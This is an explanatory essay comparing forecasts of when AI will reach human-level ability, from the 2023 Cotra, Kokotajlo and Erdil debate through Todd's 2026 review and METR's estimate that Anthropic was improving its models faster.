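Cotra thought language models were bad at learning from examples in the prompt. In a typical demonstration, the prompt gave GPT-3 a few English sentences with their French translations, and GPT-3 then translated another one. But it had already learned both languages, so the examples only showed it that the task was to translate. GPT-4 could pick up the rules of an unfamiliar party game, but Cotra thought it was still much worse than people at this kind of learning.

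People can also apply their abilities to very different tasks. Human brains that evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah now run companies. Cotra wasn't sure that AI would be able to do anything similar within a decade, and leaned slightly towards no.

Her median was still 13 years because she thought AI could do without it. Developers could train instincts for programming into a model, similar to a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon. The model could also write down what it learned and look it up later. But she expected this to leave awkward gaps that would take bigger models or more engineering to fill.

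Kokotajlo found the abstract argument plausible but less convincing when he thought about the actual work of an AI company. GPT-4 was already good at programming, and he didn't believe that getting from there to an AI engineer that thinks ten times as fast as a person would take ten years, or 10,000 times as much training computation. Cotra replied that 10,000 times was less than two full GPT generations and sounded about right to her.

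Erdil gave the problem more weight than either of them. He had seen reports that GPT-4 could hardly play tic-tac-toe, though a full solution to the game could well have been in its training data. The debate's moderator suspected that a line of text was a bad way to show a model the board, but Erdil knew of an unconfirmed report that the version with vision couldn't play either. He expected the systems of 2033 to be very good at some things and to have equally strange weaknesses elsewhere, which would matter a lot to a firm that wanted to replace its staff.

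Erdil gave newer examples in Erdil and Barnett (2025), *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast with a colleague at Epoch. In one puzzle, a model has to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, and is told that if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In another, finding the password among ten files earns $3 and opening each file costs $1. The search costs over $5 on average, so it is better not to play, but the models played anyway. Matthew Barnett thought AI companies could fix such failures within years, as they had fixed earlier ones in games, language and mathematics. Erdil answered that the earlier successes came in a decade when computing power grew by nine orders of magnitude, and that solving one problem tends to uncover another.

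During the 2023 debate, another participant asked Erdil to imagine a system that trains on some kinds of video game, then gets decent at a completely different kind after about an hour of play. He said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move his timeline substantially towards Cotra's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fairly close in September 2026, when it solved nearly all of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games using a harness that suited it. But those games are small and two-dimensional, and outsiders don't know how much similar material Astra had trained on.

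Gaps also remain in the work that models do best. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks of the length where a model succeeds half the time, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. The third it never completes looks more like the lasting gaps that Erdil and Cotra expected than like random errors, because a model that failed at random would eventually complete nearly every task if it kept trying.

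### From a capable model to a useful one

Cotra's other main reason for a longer wait was "schlep", the tedious work of turning a promising model into something people can rely on. The AI products of 2023 were about as good as those she had naively pictured for 2021. She had also repeatedly overestimated how much economic value would follow from impressive lab results.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had made a similar mistake by assuming that at least one company would eagerly pursue the fastest route to AGI. But he thought the companies' failure to do so delayed AGI by a few years at most. An AI company can use a clumsy tool in its own research straight away, whereas a product for the public has to work for everyone. By the time AI could do an engineer's job, it could do most of the tedious work too.

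Kokotajlo estimated that his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with such engineers. The moderator wondered how much that would help if progress mostly came from larger computers, which engineers can't speed up. Kokotajlo replied that about half of progress came from better algorithms, and that he meant a tenfold speed-up in that half. Cotra thought tenfold was a lot. She expected the first systems that seemed to do an engineer's work to give a much smaller speed-up until companies had reorganised their work around them.

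Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, sided with the moderator. He argued that testing a new algorithm takes computing power, and that many of the most important improvements work only in very large models, so a million simulated researchers would soon have to wait for chips. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong", because nobody knows how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

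Programmers' experience since then gives some support to each side. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected that making them work would take a decade. Two months later he called them a powerful alien tool. 80,000 Hours suggests that models had become just reliable enough at each step that delegating a well-specified job was quicker than doing it oneself. If so, better models had removed much of the schlep, as Kokotajlo hoped.

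Progress was slower outside programming. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Those projects are a closer match to the 99% yardstick than any programming test, and AI's results on them fell far short of it.

### Will the cheap computing power run out first?

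In 2023 companies could still get much more computing power by spending more on it. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. She thought growth would then slow because of the supply limits described earlier. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace 99% of remote workers before the slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

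Cotra remarked that it is very hard to argue about 25% against 50%. In odds, her figure is one to three and his is about one to one. A single observation three times as likely if he was right would have closed the gap, and each of them could easily have had in mind an observation that the other discounted. But as in the earlier two-scenario example, a small disagreement about the period of cheap growth produces a large difference between medians.

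Erdil expected training runs to reach $10^{28}$ to $10^{30}$ operations within five to ten years, roughly 500 to 50,000 times GPT-4's, and didn't think that would be enough to replace people at most tasks. He thought AI might earn individual companies about $30 billion a year by 2033, and that the industry would look much like the technology industry of 2023. Anthropic's revenue had already reached a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That shows he underestimated demand for AI, but a product can earn that much without replacing most of the people who use it.

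By 2025 Erdil was also worried about the computing power needed to run AI after training. He estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second. If a human brain performs about $10^{15}$, they matched only

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{21}}{10^{15}} = 4 \text{ million brains}.$$

A common reply is that once AI can do something, it soon does it far more cheaply than people. Erdil thought this advantage shrank as AI took on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put the advantage at about 1,000 times for translation and less than ten times for a research agent that searches the web. This fits Moravec's paradox, the idea that computers are worst at the abilities evolution has had longest to refine. Erdil calculated that, with present trends in chip prices and spending of $10 trillion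 a year, AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

One could object that AI would replace the most productive workers first, and that a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. Erdil pointed out in response that the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100, close to the world's average output per person, and that this figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out. It may have started growing, since 80,000 Hours reports that the price of renting an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although much better chips were available by then.

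### Does everything take longer than expected?

Under Hofstadter's law, a project always takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Cotra felt that Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for such delays. Kokotajlo said he allowed for about three extra years. One of the others replied that the allowance should be proportional to the length of the forecast, unless there is a specific reason to add a fixed number of years.

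Kokotajlo answered that the law describes people who plan a series of steps and forget what can go wrong, and that it doesn't apply to extrapolation. Nobody extrapolating from decades of steady improvement in computer chips halves the slope to allow for surprises. His shortest scenarios did consist of imagined steps, so he had lengthened those. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, and doubled the wait to get 2027.

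That seems right about the trend lines. But to decide which point on a line would be enough for AGI, forecasters have to imagine what a system at that point could do, and people forget the obstacles when they imagine this.

Erdil showed that forecasts also depend heavily on which trend the forecaster extends, and how. Workers' share of American income has changed so little that extending its trend would put automation a century or more away. He preferred Nvidia's revenue, because it is public and covers most of the industry. He estimated that automating all remote work would correspond to revenue of roughly $20 trillion a year, which he got by scaling up American wages for jobs that people can do from home, about $7.4 trillion a year, to the whole world. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but it would take centuries if it grew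 by the same number of dollars every quarter, as it had since early 2023.

Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. At a constant rate the whole climb takes seven years. With his slowdown, each doubling takes $1/0.7$ times as long as the one before, and the total is

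$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{k} \approx 26 \text{ years}.$$

Erdil pointed to the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. His median forecast for automating remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. AI revenue growth had not slowed by the middle of 2026, when the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annual rate of 700%. The evidence since 2025 is therefore against the slowdown he expected, although growth could still slow.

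### If the model is wrong

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models that estimate how much computation AGI would take and when that much will be available. Kokotajlo had considered about half a dozen methods in 2020, including surveys of researchers and trends in world output, and thought this one was better than the others. Erdil had also built models of this kind, and said he would have ended up close to Cotra's forecast if he had fully trusted them.

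But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw "no other clear path" to AGI. Researchers might get there through better software alone, for instance, but he found that much less compelling. He thought it reasonable to assume a long wait for a technology that is possible in principle but that nobody has a definite plan to build. He gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

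Cotra replied that "more computing power will help" is a very broad idea. It covers agents built from language models, simulations of evolution and much in between, so it deserves more trust than any one version. She added that it was almost the only approach that had helped earlier forecasters guess when AI would become interesting, and she thought Moravec's predictions looked very good.

Erdil was less impressed. As he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain in about 2010. If Cotra's median was right and it happened around 2037, the wait would be 49 years instead of 22. Erdil had also made a mistake about Cotra's earlier model, which used the total computation performed by evolution as an upper limit on what AGI might need. He had thought this limit was solid until he realised that we could only be asking the question on a planet where evolution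 had produced intelligence, perhaps by luck. Correcting for this made little difference, but he hadn't anticipated the problem and assumed there were others like it.

Kokotajlo asked why solving the remaining problems should take 30 years after 2030, rather than three or 300. Erdil admitted that he was mostly stating the odds at which he would bet. His doubts about the models are a good reason for a wide forecast, but they don't explain why its median should be 40 years away. One reader of the debate argued that unknown factors should add probability to earlier dates as well as later ones, because they might include unexpected shortcuts.

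Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, tried to estimate the chances without assuming that the current path leads to AGI. The human brain shows that some learning algorithm can do the job with computing power that companies already have. Evolution found it using at most about $10^{45}$ operations, and AI researchers have so far used perhaps $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$. If the search could succeed at any order of magnitude in between with equal probability, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives a chance of up to

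$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%.$$

He halved this figure because the method might be wrong, then noted that developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, which pushes the figure up again. So even someone who expects a wait of decades can estimate a chance of 10% or more by 2030.

### LeCun and Chollet on what is missing

Erdil suspected that something important was missing but doubted that it was any particular thing people could name. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was more specific, arguing in 2024 that language models had at best a primitive form of four abilities that human-level intelligence needs: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.

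LeCun thought text alone couldn't supply them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the eyes transmit 20 million bytes a second. That is around $10^{15}$ bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. He wanted AI to learn a world model from video and other sensory data, so that it could predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan.

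By 2026 LeCun had left Meta to start AMI Labs, which works on world models, and he still thought language models would not reach human-level intelligence. His comparison has obvious weaknesses. Most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people blind from birth reason as well as anyone else. Developers also now train models on both images and text. And when agents became much more useful in late 2025, 80,000 Hours found no progress on world models or continual learning that would explain it. More computing power and more reinforcement learning seemed to have been enough.

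LeCun's objection is stronger if human-level AI has to include physical skills. A robot that clears a table must predict what will happen when it pulls on the cloth, and an AI's success at proving theorems is little evidence that it can do this. The 2024 question was about reasoning on most problems, and on that question his objection looks weaker now than it did then, at least for reasoning and planning.

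François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objected to how people measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a high score at a task shows little by itself, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. What counts is how efficiently a system learns. Simplified, his measure is an average over many tasks of

$$\frac{\text{how different the task is from anything met before}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

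In 2024 François Chollet argued that language models mostly recombined patterns they had stored. They could pass the bar exam and still fail grid puzzles that a child could do.

Systems have since scored above 90% on all three versions of ARC-AGI, though on the newest they needed a suitable harness. Chollet has been fairly consistent, although some critics accuse him of moving the goalposts by making a harder test each time. He had said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded, still didn't claim that Astra was AGI.

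High scores can't refute Chollet's definition, since practice on similar puzzles makes the denominator larger. The definition is also hard to test from outside, because companies rarely disclose what their models have practised on. And it may not matter much for forecasting when AI will be able to do most jobs. If developers can train a model on nearly everything an engineer does, it could replace the engineer despite learning far less efficiently. Chollet's objection matters most for work that keeps changing or that nobody has practised before. It doesn't imply a particular date, since someone could agree with him and still think researchers will soon find a more efficient way to learn.

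### The record of earlier forecasts

Many people distrust short timelines because AI researchers have been wrong before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *How we're predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing.

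But public predictions may give a misleading picture of what most researchers believed. In the 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as made the known public predictions before 1980. His survey suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the whole survey as one prediction. So the best-known forecasts were too early partly because the people who made them were unusually optimistic.

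Even taken at face value, the review shows that experts' dates carry little information, which is no reason to prefer a late date to an early one. Armstrong's follow-up study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Ray Kurzweil. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that models were more reliable than their judgment. This favours Kokotajlo and Cotra's method over plain intuition, but also Erdil's wide range over their narrower ones.

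Forecasts of particular achievements, though, have often been too late. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them in 2022. Researchers in a later survey were also late on simple Python programs, as described earlier. The superforecasters who in 2022 gave such distant dates for AGI also made forecasts about the growth of training computation that had proved wrong by early 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. But researchers weren't late on everything, since by 2023 they had moved to later dates for most of the tasks first forecast in 2016.

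Erdil thinks people go wrong by assuming that future AI will be a better version of today's. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. A few years later a popular book described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, because that was what the systems of the time did. A table of AI's abilities that Andrew Ng published in 2016 included no programming, mathematics or image generation. Anyone who assumed in any of those years that AI's weaknesses would last would have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

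The same person can make both errors, expecting AI to take longer to pass a test than it does and expecting it to be able to do more once it has passed. Simon's generation expected a machine that played good chess to be close to general intelligence, but chess programs got good without coming close to it. Cotra described the same pattern in her own forecasts, where AI systems impressed her in the lab but then proved less useful than she had expected.

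## How have the forecasts of 2024 held up, and where do the same people put the date now?

Most of the median dates given in 2024 are still in the future, so it's too early to judge them. A median that has passed isn't necessarily a mistake, because a forecaster whose median is 2026 thinks AI is as likely to reach human-level reasoning after that date as before it.

The years since 2024 also tell us less than one might expect about whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and another gave 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had put 60% on that outcome and the second 95%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the first with a weight of

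$$\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.95} \approx 39\%,$$

which is only a little less than before.

Predictions about what AI would be able to do before AGI are a better test, because they show how well a forecaster judged the speed of progress. But she could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive, because she might have misjudged how much more progress it requires.

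### Dated claims from 2023 and 2024

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model on its own and build a payment-processing website. AI can almost certainly do the first already. In METR's recent tests, models sped up a training run that volunteers had already made much faster, which is harder than ordinary fine-tuning. It is less clear whether AI can build the website, because the site has to be secure and a quick demonstration wouldn't show that. But the survey asked only whether a well-funded lab could get an AI to do the job within a year, and by that standard AI can probably do it too. The researchers' forecasts for both tasks therefore seem to have been slightly too late.

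Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. This was true of exams almost at once, since o1 beat people with doctorates on hard science questions that September. It is much more doubtful for paid work, because AI still failed at more than 95% of the remote freelance projects in one set of tests. He didn't say what "outpace" meant, so we can't tell whether he was right.

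His guess about revenue is easier to check. He extended the growth of OpenAI's revenue, naively by his own account, and estimated that a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that rate by July, but only combined. That is quite close for a two-year extrapolation of revenue that was doubling every six months.

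Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. He was wrong, as the leading models of late 2025 still failed about half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person five hours, and they couldn't retain what they had done the week before.

On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Musk posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example is a fair reply to a claim about intelligence in general, though driving isn't a test of reasoning.

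The three people who debated timelines in November 2023 also made predictions about the next few years, and in early 2025 all three reviewed what they had said.

Around the time of the debate, Ajeya Cotra was funding new tests for agents, with tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected models to need two or three years to saturate the tests, but by early 2025 they were on course to do so in about half that time. However, she had once again overestimated how much people who don't write programs would get out of AI. She had expected a product that could book flights and reserve tables to arrive before agents could do hour-long programming tasks, and it hadn't. If such assistants had appeared as well as the fast benchmark progress, she said, her timeline would have been the same as Daniel Kokotajlo's.

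Ege Erdil had suggested AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. Less than two years later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores. His forecast of AI companies' revenue was too low by an even wider margin, and he found the early revenue figures particularly persuasive. But he thought progress on staying coherent through long tasks had only followed its existing trend, which he gave as a reason for not shortening his timeline more.

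Ryan Greenblatt thought Kokotajlo's 2024 scenario showed substantially, though not hugely, faster progress than occurred that year. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't meant the scenario as a forecast, and that its events came about a year earlier than in his median forecast. He said agents had done better on the important tests than he expected, but big new models had come out more slowly.

### Todd's comparison

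In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, compared different groups' predictions with 18 months of results. He concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

He took many of the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro, one of the tests in the table, consists of hard programming-contest problems.

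| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
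| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (the scenario *AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

The last row is striking because *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was a deliberately fast scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

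Todd chose which forecasts to assess, and some were his own. He also had a reason to defend his 2025 article, which critics had accused of repeating company hype. But he is open about his misses. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and two were much too slow. He also says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

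A bigger problem is that the six rows aren't independent evidence. Most concern mathematics, programming or sales, so one surprise could have produced several of the errors. Todd more or less says this happened. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a model's score grows by a steady percentage, it goes from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to go from 2% to 4%, but he had expected it to reach only about 12%.

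None of the rows measures how well AI does messy work without help, which is where Ramez Naam found the slowest progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which forecasters did much better at predicting scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering test, and somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). They missed badly only on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. They had expected FrontierMath to reach 40% a year before the date for which Todd predicted 32%. So "almost everyone" is too strong, at least for people who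 followed the benchmarks closely.

His ranking of the groups has better support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, and language models scored significantly higher than expected on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This matters for anyone who used the superforecasters' very late AGI dates to temper enthusiasts' forecasts. Their skill at predicting elections and wars apparently didn't carry over to AI, even for questions only a few years ahead.

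Todd's rule is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2023 that human-level AI could be two or three years away, it would arrive between 2025 and 2032. But a rule based on predictions about the next few months may not work for AGI, because nobody knows how much work remains.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Eric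 Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, with a July 2025 prediction that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

The Riemann proof of November 2026 very probably meets the panel's condition. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks on 27 November and that all the main ones succeeded. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies for that month's results, but the condition allows for a good deal of human help.

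### How the dates have moved

The table follows forecasters from about 2024 to their latest dates. The milestones differ between rows and sometimes change within one.

| Forecaster | Milestone | First date | Later revisions | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | About 2027 | | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | 2031 | | October 2032 (July 2026) |
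| Ege Erdil | Nearly all remote jobs | 2063 | About 2055 (early 2025) | About 2045 (later in 2025) |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2034 or later | 2030 to 2035 (December 2025), about 2030 (May 2026) | 2028 or 2029 (later in 2026) |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal" AGI | 50% by 2028 | | 65% by 2028 (November 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 (February 2025), end of 2029 (August 2025) | See next row |
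| AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental work | | | 35% to 65% by the end of 2027 (November 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | | | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |

Cotra isn't in the table because she gave no new date. In early 2025 she said her timeline was close to Greenblatt's, and Greenblatt placed himself at the geometric mean of her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. If he meant their waits of 13 and four years, that comes to

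$$\sqrt{13 \times 4} \approx 7 \text{ years},$$

or a median in the early 2030s.

The Metaculus dates have moved later, which may only reflect the time that has passed without AGI. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, so perhaps a fifth of their probability lay before July 2026. AGI had not arrived by then, so if nothing else had changed, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 60% chance. Judging by how Metaculus forecasts usually spread out, that is around three years after the old median. The median actually moved by less than two years, so events since 2024 seem to have made these forecasters slightly more optimistic about the speed of progress.

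AI companies have little commercial reason to run all four of the weaker question's tests on one system, so the forecast date for that question also depends partly on when someone chooses to do so.

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast much further. In late 2024 he reportedly thought AI that reasons as well as people was at least a decade away, and by the second half of 2026 he was saying two to three years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, so the change doesn't obviously come from a weaker definition. Tom's Guide links it partly to progress with autonomous agents. Hassabis also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which is a reason to rely on his estimate rather than his tone.

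Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has changed his forecast less. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By minimal AGI he means roughly AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. He thought it was too early to say that anyone had achieved AGI. Inc. Russia reports that he had raised his estimate to 65% by the end of November, and connects the change with that month's run of scientific results.

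Legg's odds rose from even to a little under two to one. Evidence about twice as likely if AGI comes soon as if it does not would justify that change. Whether a month of proofs is such evidence depends on how far success in mathematics carries over to problems whose answers no computer can check. Many of the other November results still had no independent confirmation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every job that isn't mainly physical. The date is hard to compare with the others because of that definition and because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The typical panelist gave arrival by 2100 an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and an unconditional median would be later still. That median would be well after the 2042 that researchers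 gave AI Impacts in 2024 for a definition that is, if anything, stricter. Largely the same forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but they could still be right that AI will take decades to outdo good managers and teachers.

### The AI Futures Project and METR's estimate

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and went on to lead the AI Futures Project. His median forecast has moved both earlier and later. In February 2025 he moved it from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Eli Lifland's argument about benchmarks and gaps persuaded him. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept its scenario centred on 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year, and that other members had later medians. By August 2025 his median was the end of 2029.

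A year later the group was forecasting a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland was far from certain, since the date by which he thought the milestone 90% likely to arrive was October 2070.

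Their favourite method starts from "uplift", the factor $u$ by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If $u-1$ doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$D \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{target}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the target. That puts the target 21 months away, in May 2028. The date is sensitive to the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who benefit most from AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 pushes the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 to spring 2030.

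They also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists some predictions that clearly failed, including one that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland put his own date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had made the same adjustment in 2025 and thought it had turned out well.

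All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Several companies called for a slower pace in 2026, so the dates aren't simple predictions of what will happen.

METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had put an even chance on reaching that point before 2029. METR's estimate was the single biggest reason for the change.

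METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its public case mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By that measure, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical margin of error, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

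The comparison also depends on the baseline. Infobae notes that METR acknowledged growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a separate, earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which already existed for most of METR's baseline period.

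Anthropic's staff described much larger effects in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

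To get from METR's figures to a date, Lifland and colleagues first had to separate AI's contribution from everything else. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone gives

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7.$$

They used this figure, and it shocked them. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. Using the 1.4 for all developers instead gives about 1.3, the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. The report was therefore either astonishing or roughly as expected, depending on which of the two readings of the index is used.

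When a model assigns less than a 4% chance to a result this uncertain, there is reason to doubt both the measurement and the model. Lifland and colleagues mostly changed the model. They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of these methods draw on data or staff surveys from the same company. The group also said it had published in a hurry and couldn't yet tell where its earlier model had gone wrong.

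Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and evidence of rapid progress might appeal to investors. METR took no payment for the work. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would settle it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said METR had found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

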